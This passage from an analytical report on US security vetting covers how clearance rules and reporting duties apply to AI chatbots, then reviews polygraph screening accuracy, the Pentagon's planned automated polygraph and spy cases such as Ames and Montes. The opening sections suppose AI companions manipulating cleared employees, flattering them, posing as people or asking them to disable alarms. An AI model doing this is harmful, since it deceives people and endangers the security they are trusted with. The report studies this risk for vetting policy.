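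Whether an AI system is an "individual" is debatable. The directive does not define the word, which normally means a human being, and it was almost certainly not written with chatbots in mind in 2016. But the condition is meant to identify people whom someone could manipulate, and if an AI system could use a secret to manipulate an employee, so could any person who learned it. An adjudicator could therefore apply the condition without deciding whether an AI system is an individual.

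The more serious limit is that the condition begins with the insider's own conduct. The directive's main example is activity that, if known, could damage the person's standing, which is classic blackmail material. An analyst who hides an intimate relationship with an AI companion from her husband might well fit. But an AI system could also win her over by making arguments, flattering her or posing as a colleague, and she need not have done anything shameful in any of these cases. Mitigation is limited in the same way. If she tells her husband, the relationship can no longer be used to blackmail her, but the companion can go on persuading her as before.

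Adjudicators could stretch "conduct" to include heavy reliance on a chatbot, but they could not treat ordinary use as a warning sign because it is too common. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the military's generative AI platform, has had more than 1.3 million users.

The personal-conduct guideline also covers adverse information that falls under no other guideline, if it suggests poor judgment or untrustworthiness. Together with the phrase "other individual or group", this provision lets an adjudicator act on a dangerous relationship with an AI system once it is recorded in the file. The larger problem is getting it recorded, since the questions about an applicant's contacts concern foreign nationals.

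### The duty to report contacts

ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) requires people who already hold a clearance to report certain events themselves. They must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, even if it happens only once. They must also report a continuing relationship with a known foreign national that involves affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreigner. Casual public contact is exempt. The same rules apply in person and online. According to *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a friendship over the messaging app Signal counts the same as one over dinner.

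The duty to report foreign contacts does not cover domestic recruiters. It also does not fit AI systems, because the directive defines a foreign national as a "person" without American citizenship or nationality. If a chatbot poses as a woman in Ohio, the employee has no foreign contact to report, even if a foreign service is running it. A conscientious employee will report a chatbot that poses as a woman in Kyiv, and the security office may then discover the deception.

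Under a separate and much broader duty, employees must report any attempt to obtain classified or legally protected information by "elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement", and the directive adds "regardless of means". The recruiter need not be foreign or even human. A report should include the names of the people involved where available, the method of contact and any electronic address, so an employee could complete one about a chatbot.

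This provision is the strongest in either directive for dealing with an AI recruiter, but it depends on the employee recognising elicitation, which works by seeming like ordinary conversation. It also covers only attempts to get information. It would not require a technician to report an AI system that asked him to plug in a device or switch off an alarm but did not ask for secrets.

Other reporting duties might reveal signs of recruitment. People with Top Secret access must report any unusual financial gain of $10,000 or more from any source, but those with only Secret access need not. All cleared staff must report colleagues who show unexplained wealth or whose behavior raises doubts about their eligibility for a clearance.

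Even without AI, employees can find the system confusing. ClearanceJobs points out that the form and the reporting directive use different terms when covering foreign contacts, and that employees with a Top Secret clearance must report getting married but those with a Secret clearance need not. Some security officers insist that both groups report it. Employees who are unsure whether to report a marriage are unlikely to realize without help that a chatbot might be reportable.

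### Guidance on relationships with chatbots

Scientific American's 2023 opinion article *Chatbot Honeypot* warned that lonely employees with secret jobs might confide in AI companions, and complained that there was no counterintelligence guidance for people who use them. As of late 2026, there still seems to be no public federal rule on whether clearance holders should report a close relationship with a chatbot.

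The official text that comes closest to addressing AI recruiters is CISA's revised guide to insider threats, published on 9 September 2026. It has new material on AI "used to manipulate or deceive", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* describes the targets as individuals within an organisation. But the guide is voluntary advice for organisations of all kinds, and it does not change the clearance criteria or require anyone to report anything.

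Security offices may already be asking about AI use that the written rules don't address. John Berry, a lawyer who represents people in clearance disputes, writes in ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026) that questions about the use of AI applications already come up in his intelligence-community cases. He thinks that using an AI companion is not disqualifying in itself, but that relying on one excessively could raise doubts about a person's judgment or susceptibility to manipulation. This is his reading of the guidelines, not an official position. The danger he describes is also the traditional one, that a foreign power could exploit an employee's attachment to a companion.

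Proposals for new rules also tend to focus on foreign threats. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, has recommended banning AI companions from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and making app stores label where companion apps come from, according to CALÓ News' *What AI Companions Mean for National Security*. Those measures would make it harder for a foreign service to recruit through its own companion app, but they would not address a companion built in California that began asking an analyst for favors without its developers intending it.

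## Running a polygraph screening test, and how accurate it is

A polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating, and an examiner infers from these whether the person is telling the truth. The Defense Department ran more than 43,000 tests in one year around 2011, most of them to screen applicants and staff rather than to investigate an offence, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012).

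### What happens in a session

The examiner first goes through the questions with the applicant. This is especially important in screening because the questions are broad. An applicant asked whether she has ever mishandled classified information, for example, has to decide whether it counts that she once left her computer unlocked while she went to the bathroom. If she mentions it beforehand, the examiner can exclude it from the question. Some examiners also run a short demonstration to convince her that the machine works. The National Research Council found mixed results on whether this demonstration makes the test more accurate, with some support for the idea.

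She then answers yes or no while the machine records. The relevant questions concern what the agency wants to know, such as whether she has had unauthorised contact with foreigners. The examiner mixes these with comparison questions about common misdeeds, such as whether she has ever lied to someone who trusted her. In numerical scoring, the examiner compares her reactions to the two kinds of question, adding points when she reacted more strongly to the comparison question and subtracting them when she reacted more strongly to the relevant one. CBS News' *Lee Polygraph Scores* contains score sheets from a 1998 test for the Department of Energy, in which a total of plus three or more counted as truthful, minus three or less as deceptive, and anything in between as inconclusive.

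Few screening tests produce a significant response. When one does, the examiner asks the applicant to explain it, and many people then volunteer damaging information about themselves. A former CIA officer writes in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that examiners who hinted at an anomaly have led strong applicants to bring up minor security lapses, undeclared relationships or drug use from decades earlier. He also knows of agencies that halted a clearance because the applicant reacted strongly to a question about drugs or foreign contacts, though nobody ever documented any disqualifying behavior.

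An admission gives an adjudicator something to weigh, which the charts alone do not. But it does not show that the polygraph detected anything, since people also make admissions when tested with a fake lie detector. The National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph draws out admissions more readily than a fake one.

### Counterintelligence and lifestyle questions

A counterintelligence test covers espionage, sabotage, secret foreign contacts and the disclosure of classified information. A lifestyle test covers personal conduct, such as serious crime and illegal drug use. Some agencies ask both sets of questions. The difference matters when judging a program's results, because a test that uncovers a lot of past drug use may still be poor at finding spies.

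Lifestyle questions also require an extra inference. Even if an examiner correctly finds that an applicant lied about smoking marijuana, the agency still has to predict whether he will one day betray secrets. The National Research Council could not find an explicit theory connecting the two, let alone evidence for one. An agency could reasonably exclude anyone who lies to it, whatever the lie is about, but the polygraph would then be a test of honesty about things like drug use, and its value against recruited insiders would depend on how many of them have such things to hide.

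### Why comparison questions are supposed to work

The theory is that people react most strongly to the question that worries them most. A spy worries most about the espionage question, because a truthful answer would ruin her. A loyal employee can answer that one easily, but feels uneasy when asked whether she has ever lied to someone who trusted her, because she probably has and doesn't want to admit it. The examiner therefore compares each person's reactions to the two questions, which allows for some people sweating more than others.

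The test's weak point is its assumption that a loyal employee will react less to the espionage question than to the comparison question. She knows that her career depends on the espionage question, so she may well fear it more and react as a spy is supposed to. The psychologist David Lykken argued that no set of bodily responses corresponds uniquely to deception, as the Federation of American Scientists recalled when he died. Fear, anger and surprise all produce similar changes. The National Research Council agreed, and concluded that further work on the technique could bring only modest gains in accuracy because the measurements are ambiguous.

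The same weakness could make the test unfair to some groups. There is evidence that truthful people who belong to a stigmatised group, or whom others believe guilty, can react as examiners expect liars to. In one set of training examinations at the Defense Department's polygraph school, false positives were significantly more common among 81 truthful African American examinees than among 320 truthful white ones. But nobody had published a report on those data, and a separate study of 375 tests at the school found no reliable difference in accuracy by race.

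The concealed information test does not use comparison questions. The examiner might list five file names, only one of which belongs to a stolen document. The thief should react to the real name because he recognises it, while all five should look alike to an innocent person. Critics of the ordinary polygraph tend to prefer this method, and Lykken accepted that it could help in investigating specific incidents. But the examiner needs to know a detail that only the guilty person would recognise, and an agency screening staff without knowing of any theft has no such detail.

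### What the 2003 review found

The National Research Council found 57 studies good enough to use in estimating accuracy. They contained 59 datasets from 3,681 polygraph tests. Laboratories produced 52 of the datasets, and seven came from real police or examiners' files. In a typical laboratory study, researchers had some volunteers commit a mock crime and lie about it, left the others innocent, and gave both groups a polygraph. The volunteers were mostly students, military trainees and other easily recruited people, and the median study tested only 48 of them.

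The median accuracy index was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. If an examiner sets the threshold so that the test is equally accurate for liars and truthful people, an index of 0.86 means it classifies about 78% of each group correctly. Concealed information tests had a slightly higher median (0.88) than comparison question tests (0.85), but the difference could have been due to chance.

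Results varied widely between studies. Among those where about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%, and the reviewers had little success explaining why. Accuracy did not improve over time. A technical appendix by the National Research Council gives a median accuracy index of 0.94 for studies from before 1980, 0.86 for those from the 1980s and 0.85 for later ones. Studies funded by polygraph agencies did not report higher accuracy than the rest, which counts against the suspicion that funding biased the results.

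The Council concluded that the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when the question concerns a specific incident and the person has not been trained to beat the test. It thought the published accuracy figures were almost certainly too high even for that use. Medical tests usually perform worse in ordinary clinics than in the studies that introduced them, because the patients are more varied and the staff less expert, and the Council expected the same of polygraphs.

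### How little of the evidence concerns screening

Only four of the 57 studies simulated screening, and even these had volunteers lie about a recent staged offence that they knew the test was about. In one 1989 experiment, examiners missed 66% of the guilty participants. In another experiment from the same project, examiners caught more of the guilty but could seldom tell which offence each person had committed.

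The best result came from a validation study of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, which the Department of Energy later used on its staff. The accuracy index was 0.90, and examiners caught about 85% of the liars while failing about 22% of the truthful. But the study's design made false positives look rarer than they were. Researchers told guilty volunteers to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so an examiner who had failed an innocent person found out at once, when the person didn't confess. The examiner could then look for another explanation for the person's reactions, and if there was one, the researchers removed that person from the study. Nobody looked for reasons to remove guilty people who had failed.

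The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The accuracy index was 0.81, but the study did not meet the National Research Council's minimum standards, and the examiners scored the charts by general impression. The questions were also more like those of a lifestyle test than a counterintelligence test.

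In several of the simulations, examiners could tell who was lying but not which answer was the lie. A real spy who reacts during a test might be questioned further about the wrong subject, admit to something minor and satisfy the examiner. The National Research Council therefore advised examiners to treat a strong reaction to one question as a possible sign of deception about any of them.

Screening should also be less accurate in principle than testing about a specific incident, because both the relevant and the comparison questions are vague. A relevant question such as "Have you ever revealed classified information?" is more like the comparison question "Have you ever broken a promise?" than "Did you take this file home yesterday?" is. Innocent and guilty people's patterns of reaction are therefore likely to differ less. *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic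 Tools* (Crewson, 2003), a review in the American Polygraph Association's journal, put the sensitivity of polygraphs in field screening at 59%, compared with 79% for medical screening tests.

Leak inquiries fall between the two uses. In August 2026 investigators polygraphed roughly 50 officers and civilians on the Pentagon's Joint Staff about press reports on depleted American munitions. They could ask about a particular leak, which makes the research on specific incidents more relevant. But if one of the 50 was the leaker, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch 80% of the guilty, would also flag about 18 innocent colleagues.

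### The examiners' case and the problem with confessions

The American Polygraph Association claims 80% to 94% accuracy, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026). Its figures come from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The lower end is close to what the National Research Council's medians imply, so the two organizations disagree less about the published results than about how accurate polygraphs are outside the studies.

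Practitioners argue that laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy, because a real criminal has much more to fear than a student who has pretended to steal a ring and should react more strongly. Two meta-analyses found higher accuracy where participants were more motivated, though both had limitations that prevented firm conclusions. The counterargument is that innocent people also react more strongly when they could lose their job over a false accusation. Only one laboratory study gave participants something serious to lose outside the test room, and it was too small to settle the question.

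Field studies test real suspects rather than students, but it is hard to establish which suspects were guilty. Researchers often rely on confessions, which examiners obtain mainly by questioning people who failed the test. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a useless test that fails half of them at random. Examiners press the 50 who failed, and 20 confess, while the 50 who passed go home. A researcher who counts only confessed cases as proven will find 20 guilty people, all of whom failed, and conclude that the test catches 100% of the guilty.

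None of the seven field studies established guilt fully independently of the polygraph. One reported no errors and seven inconclusive results in 122 tests. It was the doctoral dissertation of a polygraph company's president, who had developed the technique he was testing. Researchers could avoid relying on the polygraph to establish guilt by using only cases settled by other evidence, such as a fingerprint, but such cases are scarce and may differ from the rest.

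*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), published in *Law and Human Behavior*, updated the National Research Council's 2003 review. Polygraph supporters were citing that review to support claims of 90% accuracy or better. The update rejected both the claims and that reading of the review. It found that the quality of research had changed little in fifteen years, and concluded that the test's error rate was still unknown. The association's percentages may be right for some uses, but nobody has shown that they apply to loyal employees in routine screening.

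### One set of charts, read as a pass and a failure

The FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, of giving China secrets about an American warhead. On 23 December 1998 a contractor gave him a polygraph test for the Department of Energy. The examiner asked whether Lee had committed espionage, given classified weapons data to an unauthorised person, had contact with anyone in order to commit espionage, or had personal contact with anyone he knew to have committed it. Lee answered no to all four questions. Opinions on the result differed widely.

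| Reader | Judgment on the December 1998 test |
|---|---|
| The examiner and two reviewers in Albuquerque | Truthful on all four questions |
| A later reviewer at the Department of Energy | Could not substantiate that finding and gave no opinion |
| The FBI's polygraph unit | Did not pass; "inconclusive if not deceptive" |
| Richard Keifer, former head of the FBI's polygraph program, who saw only the scores | Among the most truthful scores he had ever seen |

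In January 1999 the FBI's Albuquerque office wrote an analysis that in effect cleared Lee, partly because he had passed his polygraph test. The Department of Energy was about to restore his access to secrets when the FBI's polygraph unit reported that he had failed the test. The FBI gave him its own test on 10 February, and its examiner found two answers deceptive and two inconclusive. In an interrogation on 7 March, an agent told Lee at least 30 times that he had failed his polygraphs, according to Attkisson's *Wen Ho Lee's Problematic Polygraph*.

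A Justice Department review, *The FBI's Investigation of Wen Ho Lee and Sylvia Lee*, treated Wen Ho Lee's original pass as a mistake. It also criticised the questions, three of which used the legal term "espionage", which an FBI official thought confusing in a polygraph. Keifer, who by then chaired the American Polygraph Association, called the scores "crystal clear" and said that two examiners should never differ so much over the same chart. The government indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information but never charged him with espionage (Congressional Research Service, *China*). Nobody can say which examiners were right, because there is no independent proof of whether his answers were true.

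Examiners' expectations may explain some disagreements of this kind. In one experiment that the National Research Council reviewed, scorers' beliefs about a suspect affected how they read charts that others had judged inconclusive, but not charts with a clear result. Lee's charts were supposedly clear, so expectations could explain the disagreement over them only if the original scores were wrong. It is also uncertain how often examiners disagree, because about half of the data sets with human scoring had no information on differences between scorers.

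### People trained to beat the test

All these accuracy figures come from people who had not trained to defeat the polygraph. Laboratory studies have found that some trained subjects can pass while lying, at least under certain conditions. The National Research Council could not determine whether a skilled examiner would notice what they were doing. It asked federal agencies for any classified research on the subject, and they disclosed none.

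Polygraph screening may be less accurate for professional spies, the people it is meant to find, than for the minor offenders who supply most admissions. A foreign intelligence service has the money and the motive to prepare its agents for the test, whereas an ordinary employee with an embarrassing past has neither.

### The Pentagon's attempt to modernise the polygraph

Software that scored every chart by the same rules could prevent a dispute like the one over Lee. The Pentagon's planned replacement, Polygraph Next or Polygraph+, would combine automated scoring with sensors that don't touch the body. DCSA has requested $6.42 million for fiscal year 2027 and plans to spend about $30.3 million through 2031, according to Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector*. Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026.

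In 2023 the Pentagon's innovation unit chose two firms to build prototypes. Presage was to measure pulse and breathing with ordinary cameras, while Altec drew on its experience with medical sensors. The Potomac Officers Club, a trade group for defense contractors, reported that several universities would evaluate the results. The Pentagon has separately tested software that infers deception from eye movements and pupil changes. Trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency gave mixed results, so DCSA's polygraph center commissioned a new scoring algorithm from a government laboratory (Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*).

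Researchers working for the Pentagon have also tried to detect deception from what people say and how they say it. In October 2026, Military Times reported on slides, obtained by Defense News, that describe work since 2019 on AI models to detect "deceptive speech" and emotion. The Air Force trained an early model on text from sources including Twitter and Reddit. A diagram from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning an applicant while language models assess her emotional state from video, sound and a transcript. Another slide sets a target of 75% accuracy for interpreting an interviewee's feelings, not for detecting lies.

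DCSA has since described the project more narrowly. In a statement emailed on 30 September 2026, it said that current research on "Modernizing Polygraph" excludes generative AI, large language models, voice analysis and facial-expression analysis, but that it would keep watching those technologies in case they became useful. DCSA did not mention the other models that scan speech and writing for deceptive patterns. It also did not exclude the machine learning described in the budget documents, which scores physiological data.

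The evidence supports leaving out voices and faces. In research so far, AI has had about a 50:50 chance of catching a lie from speech, voice or face, which is no better than guessing. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, called voice stress analysis "useless" in a review summarised by the Federation of American Scientists. But JASON also considered thermal imaging unproven for detecting deception, and the Pentagon's current budget still includes thermal cameras.

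Automated scoring of the traditional measurements is more plausible. Software can use more of the chart than a human scorer does, and copies of the same program will always give the same chart the same score. But the software has to learn from charts of people known to have lied or told the truth. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria University, points out that nobody knows whether the results of past examinations were correct. A Pentagon official said in July that the models were trained mainly on volunteers in laboratory studies. The doubts about whether laboratory results apply to real employees would also apply to software trained that way, and DCSA has published no evidence that machine learning overcomes them.

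### Countries that vet without it

The National Research Council listed Israel, Japan and Canada as the other notable users of polygraphs, for purposes including screening and criminal investigation. Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*, an older history, described the machine as "almost unknown in Europe". Developed vetting, Britain's clearance for regular access to its most secret material, has traditionally relied on questionnaires, record checks and a long interview rather than polygraphs.

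Comparing the number of known spies in European governments and the United States would not show whether the polygraph helps, because countries differ in how many secrets they hold, how hard others try to steal them and how many spies they catch. A better comparison would give the polygraph to only some employees in a single agency and measure whether it found anything that the rest of the vetting had missed. The National Research Council found essentially no evidence of that kind.

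## Spies who passed the polygraph and spies it helped to catch

No experiment has settled whether polygraph screening finds spies, so critics and supporters argue from individual cases. Critics cite people who took a polygraph while spying and kept their jobs, while supporters cite two CIA employees whose tests alerted investigators to them.

| Spy and employer | Spied for | Tested while spying | Result at the time | What led to the spy | Arrest |
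|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Koecher, CIA | Czechoslovakia | Before hiring in 1973 | Passed | Accounts differ | 1984 |
| Sharon Scranage, CIA | Ghana | 1985 | Reacted, then confessed | The test and her confession | 1985 |
| Larry Wu-tai Chin, CIA | China | 1970 | Passed | A Chinese intelligence official who helped the Americans | 1985 |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | Soviet Union, then Russia | 1986 and 1991 | Passed both | A colleague's tip and bank records | 1994 |
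| Harold Nicholson, CIA | Russia | 1995 | Signs of deception, no confession | The tests, then travel and bank records | 1996 |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | Cuba | 1994 | Passed | A colleague's suspicion and a hunt for a Cuban agent | 2001 |

### Aldrich Ames

Ames joined the CIA full time in 1962 and began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. He betrayed almost every Soviet he knew to be spying for the CIA, and ten of the agency's sources were executed. The fullest public account of his polygraphs is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), which draws heavily on an investigation by the CIA's inspector general.

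On 2 May 1986 an examiner asked Ames about secret contacts with foreign intelligence services, leaks of classified information and his finances. Ames reacted repeatedly when asked whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him, meaning asked him to work for it. He said he reacted because he had helped to pitch Soviet officials himself, a recent defector might have told Moscow about him, and someone might approach him in Rome, where he was about to move. The examiner asked the questions again, saw no reaction and passed him, and his supervisors agreed with the result.

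FBI specialists reread Ames's charts in June 1993. They thought nobody had resolved his reaction to the pitch question, and they saw significant signs of deception on questions about leaking classified material. By then the FBI was investigating him intensively, so its readers had reason to expect deception. But the CIA's examiner had noticed the reaction to the pitch question at the time and explained it away.

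Ames's next test began on 12 April 1991. He showed no reaction when he denied working for a foreign intelligence service, but reacted when asked whether he was hiding contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped and called the test incomplete. Four days later a different examiner saw no reaction to any question and passed him.

"Passed" correctly describes the official results, but it leaves out that Ames reacted to relevant questions in both years. An early press report, the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*, said simply that he had passed. Seven months after his arrest, the same newspaper's *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994) added that he had done so "despite some indications of deception".

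The 1991 examiners also asked the wrong question about money, which was whether Ames was concealing financial difficulties. He could truthfully answer no because he had plenty of money. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. In November 1989, a colleague who knew that Ames's wife did not come from a rich family had reported his spending. An investigator then found three large cash transactions and no record of a mortgage, but he left on a two-month course and nobody took over his work. The CIA later decided to wait for Ames's routine polygraph so as not to alert him.

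Security staff finished a background investigation of Ames on the day of his first 1991 polygraph session, too late for the examiner to use it. Several colleagues had told investigators about Ames's wealth, and one said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. The first examiner wrote in his notes that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". But Ames passed, which made the team hunting for the traitor less suspicious of him. The team put its inquiry into Ames on hold after a thinly sourced report from Bogotá seemed to confirm that his wife's family was wealthy.

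In spring 1992, CIA and FBI staff jointly reopened the inquiry into Aldrich Ames's finances. Bank records showed large deposits that matched the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI then tapped his phone, searched his rubbish and his house, and found his messages to Moscow. It arrested him on 21 February 1994. The polygraph did not expose him, and it probably delayed his arrest by reassuring the investigators.

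The polygraph also helped make an innocent CIA officer look guilty. In 1988 the agency investigated the officer, who had trouble getting through routine polygraphs, had made damaging admissions during them and seemed to spend too much. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. For a year the inquiry occupied the only investigator assigned to the hunt, and the CIA removed the officer from sensitive work.

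Several polygraph examiners defended the technique, telling the inspector general that Ames's examiners had been too friendly, so he wasn't afraid of being caught and his charts were meaningless. That may be true, and Ames himself said that the KGB had taught him no tricks and had only advised him to relax. But if examiners can declare a test invalid whenever a spy turns out to have passed it, no case could count as evidence against the polygraph. An agency also needs to know that a test is invalid before it relies on the result.

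Ames, who had not taken a polygraph since 1976, said he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face one the following year. Supporters of the polygraph can cite this as evidence that testing can deter spying, but Ames also said that passing in 1986 had given him confidence.

### Ana Montes

Cuban intelligence recruited Montes in late 1984, while she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) the next year and became one of its leading analysts on Cuba. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, and a judge later sentenced her to 25 years in prison, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005).

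Ana Montes took a DIA polygraph in March 1994, about nine years into her spying. It was a counterintelligence test, so it should have covered espionage and secret foreign contacts. Her lawyer said she passed (Johnson, 2002, *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once*). Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who later pursued her, wrote that she had passed "seemingly with flying colors". A critical article on AntiPolygraph.org, *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*, quotes him and adds that she was trained in Cuba to defeat the test before she joined the DIA. If so, she is a better example than Ames of a foreign service preparing an agent for the polygraph. But the training was at least eight years old by then, and nobody has shown that it was why she passed.

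Sources disagree on when Montes first attracted suspicion. The Washington Times (2003) dated it to 1994 and reported that investigators could prove nothing until late 1999. According to other accounts, a colleague voiced doubts in 1996, and the DIA identified her in 2000, when its staff matched her to clues about an unknown Cuban agent. The polygraph did not expose her in either version. The inspector general praised the final investigation as "a model of efficiency and effectiveness".

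The inspector general recommended that the Defense Department keep the charts from counterintelligence polygraphs for at least 35 years. Later reviewers could then check whether an examiner had missed something, as the FBI did in the Ames case. After Montes pleaded guilty, officials also planned to use polygraphs to check whether she was telling the truth in her debriefings. Polygraphs are better suited to debriefing than to screening because debriefers can ask about particular meetings and documents, but Montes had already beaten a polygraph once.

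### Larry Wu-tai Chin and Karl Koecher

Chin translated Chinese broadcasts and documents for the CIA and spied for China for about thirty years. He reportedly passed a CIA polygraph in 1970, roughly halfway through his spying. He retired in 1981 without arousing suspicion. Information from a Chinese intelligence official who was helping the Americans led to Chin, and he made admissions when FBI agents questioned him in November 1985. A jury convicted him the following February, and he killed himself in jail before sentencing.

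Koecher's case is harder to reconcile with the view that the polygraph works best on applicants. Czechoslovak intelligence trained him and sent him to the United States in 1965, posing as a refugee from communism. He reportedly passed a CIA polygraph before the agency hired him as a translator in 1973, although almost any question about foreign intelligence services should have troubled him. The FBI arrested him in November 1984, and the United States returned him to the Eastern Bloc in a prisoner exchange in 1986.

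The questions and charts from these two tests do not appear to be public. The examiners may have seen no reaction, or they may have seen one and accepted an excuse for it, as happened with Ames. Better-prepared examiners could help only in the second case. The CIA let both men keep their access to secrets.

### Harold Nicholson and Sharon Scranage

Nicholson was a senior CIA officer who began spying for Russia in 1994, while in Malaysia, and then taught new recruits at the agency's training centre. The CIA gave him three polygraph tests in October and December 1995 during his routine security review. According to the FBI's affidavit in support of his arrest, scoring software put the probability of deception as high as 0.97 when he denied hiding contact with a foreign intelligence service. An examiner also noticed him taking deep breaths during the comparison questions, apparently to distort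 the results.

Because spies are rare, that 0.97 did not mean a 97% chance that Nicholson was one. But the CIA and FBI followed up and found that he had repeatedly made unexplained deposits after trips abroad. They watched him meet Russians in Singapore in June 1996 and arrested him that November at an airport near Washington, on his way to another meeting. He pleaded guilty in 1997.

This is the best public example of a polygraph helping to catch a trained intelligence officer, because he confessed nothing during the tests. On the public record, the tests came before the other evidence that proved the case. The affidavit may be incomplete, since the FBI wrote it to justify an arrest and would have left out any secret source that had also pointed to him.

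Nicholson's polygraph results also came soon after the Ames investigations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had complained in 1994 that signs of deception were "often useless" unless the person also confessed. It recommended further investigating employees in very sensitive posts who kept reacting, and moving them to less sensitive work if that settled nothing. Nicholson's case shows that suspicious charts can be useful if an agency takes them seriously.

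Scranage was a CIA support assistant in Ghana, where she had an affair with Michael Soussoudis, who worked with Ghanaian intelligence and was related to the country's leader. She gave him the names of Ghanaians who were helping the CIA. When she came home in 1985, a routine polygraph raised suspicions, and she confessed under questioning. She then helped the FBI lure Soussoudis to a motel in Virginia, where agents arrested him. Scranage pleaded guilty and went to prison, and the United States exchanged Soussoudis for people Ghana was holding.

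Her confession was the decisive evidence. Like other admissions, it doesn't show that the polygraph can tell lies from truth. But without the routine test, the interview probably wouldn't have happened, and the CIA might not have learned about Soussoudis until much later, so an agency that only wants results can fairly count the case as a success.

Scranage drifted into spying through a love affair, while Koecher was a trained agent and Nicholson a professional intelligence officer. Six cases are too few to show which kind of spy the test is most likely to catch, particularly as Nicholson was caught despite his training.

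### What the programs count

Agencies publish far more about how many people they test than about any spies they find. These are the main public figures:

| Program | Number tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department screening, May 2010 to April 2011 | 41,057 tests | About 94% without a significant response |
| National Security Agency (NSA), five months | Roughly 7,500 tests | 1,470 admissions about suitability, 85 about counterintelligence |
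| Energy Department, first people screened | 2,000 people | 85 needed more testing, and examiners cleared them all |
| FBI, after Robert Hanssen's arrest | About 700 people | Fewer than 1% unresolved |

The first two rows come from the *Department of Defense Polygraph Program Process and Compliance Study* (2011), which contractors prepared for the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. The number of NSA tests is calculated from the agency's admission rate of 20.7%, assuming it counted one admission per test. The rate for the other Defense Department programs was about 12%. The NSA also asked lifestyle questions, which probably explains much of the difference.

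None of these totals is a count of spies. Even the 85 counterintelligence admissions could include people who had forgotten to report a foreign friend or taken a document home. According to Cumming, the CIA has told congressional researchers that classified studies support its use of the polygraph. Outsiders cannot check those studies.

The Defense Department study also found that cleared employees in the department's intelligence agencies usually stayed in their posts, with a conditional clearance, if they kept reacting on the polygraph but admitted nothing. Months could pass between tests, and in most cases the reviewers saw little investigation beyond further interviews. They found few suspensions and no sign that anyone was monitoring these employees' computers. Federal rules rightly stop agencies from punishing people on polygraph charts alone, but agencies are free to look at bank records.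 In 2011, seventeen years after the Senate committee's advice, someone like Nicholson might still have kept his access by admitting nothing.

### Whether minor admissions count as success

Defenders of screening reply that it has purposes besides catching spies. They argue that an applicant who hides a burglary is a poor risk even if he never meets a foreign agent, and that the polygraph keeps him out. NSA officials said that undetected crimes were generally their main reason for refusing clearances, and that they learned of these crimes almost entirely through the polygraph. A separate study found that about 38% of people with reportable offences had left them off their application forms.

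This is a good argument for using the polygraph to get admissions, but much weaker evidence that it works against recruited insiders. An applicant whose worst secret is a drug habit may admit it in the hope that the agency will forgive him, whereas a spy who confesses goes to prison. The NSA could therefore double its admissions about drugs and theft without finding any more spies.

The admissions would still help if people with such faults were much more likely to become spies. That is plausible for some faults, such as serious debt, but the number of applicants turned away can't establish it. In Ames's case, an admission did not help predict his spying. At his first CIA polygraph, in 1962, he said that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a delivery bicycle. The agency reasonably hired him anyway, and he began spying 23 years later.

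Removing risky people can also backfire. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard in 1983 after polygraph tests raised problems that included drug use and theft. This kept him out of a very sensitive post in Moscow, where he had been about to go, but he already knew about secret operations there. The agency no longer had control over him, and the angry former employee went on to sell what he knew to the KGB.

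### Why counting cases cannot settle the argument

Suppose 20 spies take a polygraph. It exposes two of them, and defectors or colleagues later expose three of the others. The public would know of five spies and might conclude that the polygraph catches 40% of spies, when the true figure is 10%. If defectors and colleagues had exposed 12 of the others, the public would know of 14 spies, and the polygraph's apparent success rate would fall to 14%, even though it had still caught two of the 20.

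The known cases are also unrepresentative, in ways that favor each side. They leave out spies who passed and were never caught, which makes the polygraph look better. They also leave out any spies it deterred and any applicants whom an agency quietly rejected without proving that they were spies, which makes it look worse. Some famous cases provide no evidence about the test's accuracy because the spies didn't take it. The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph, for example, though he spied on and off for more than twenty years.

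Passing a polygraph does not prove that someone is loyal, since Ames, Montes, Chin and Koecher all passed. Routine tests do sometimes help to catch spies, as they did with Nicholson and Scranage. How often spies pass, and how often the tests help to catch them, is unknown.

### The Pentagon's leak inquiries

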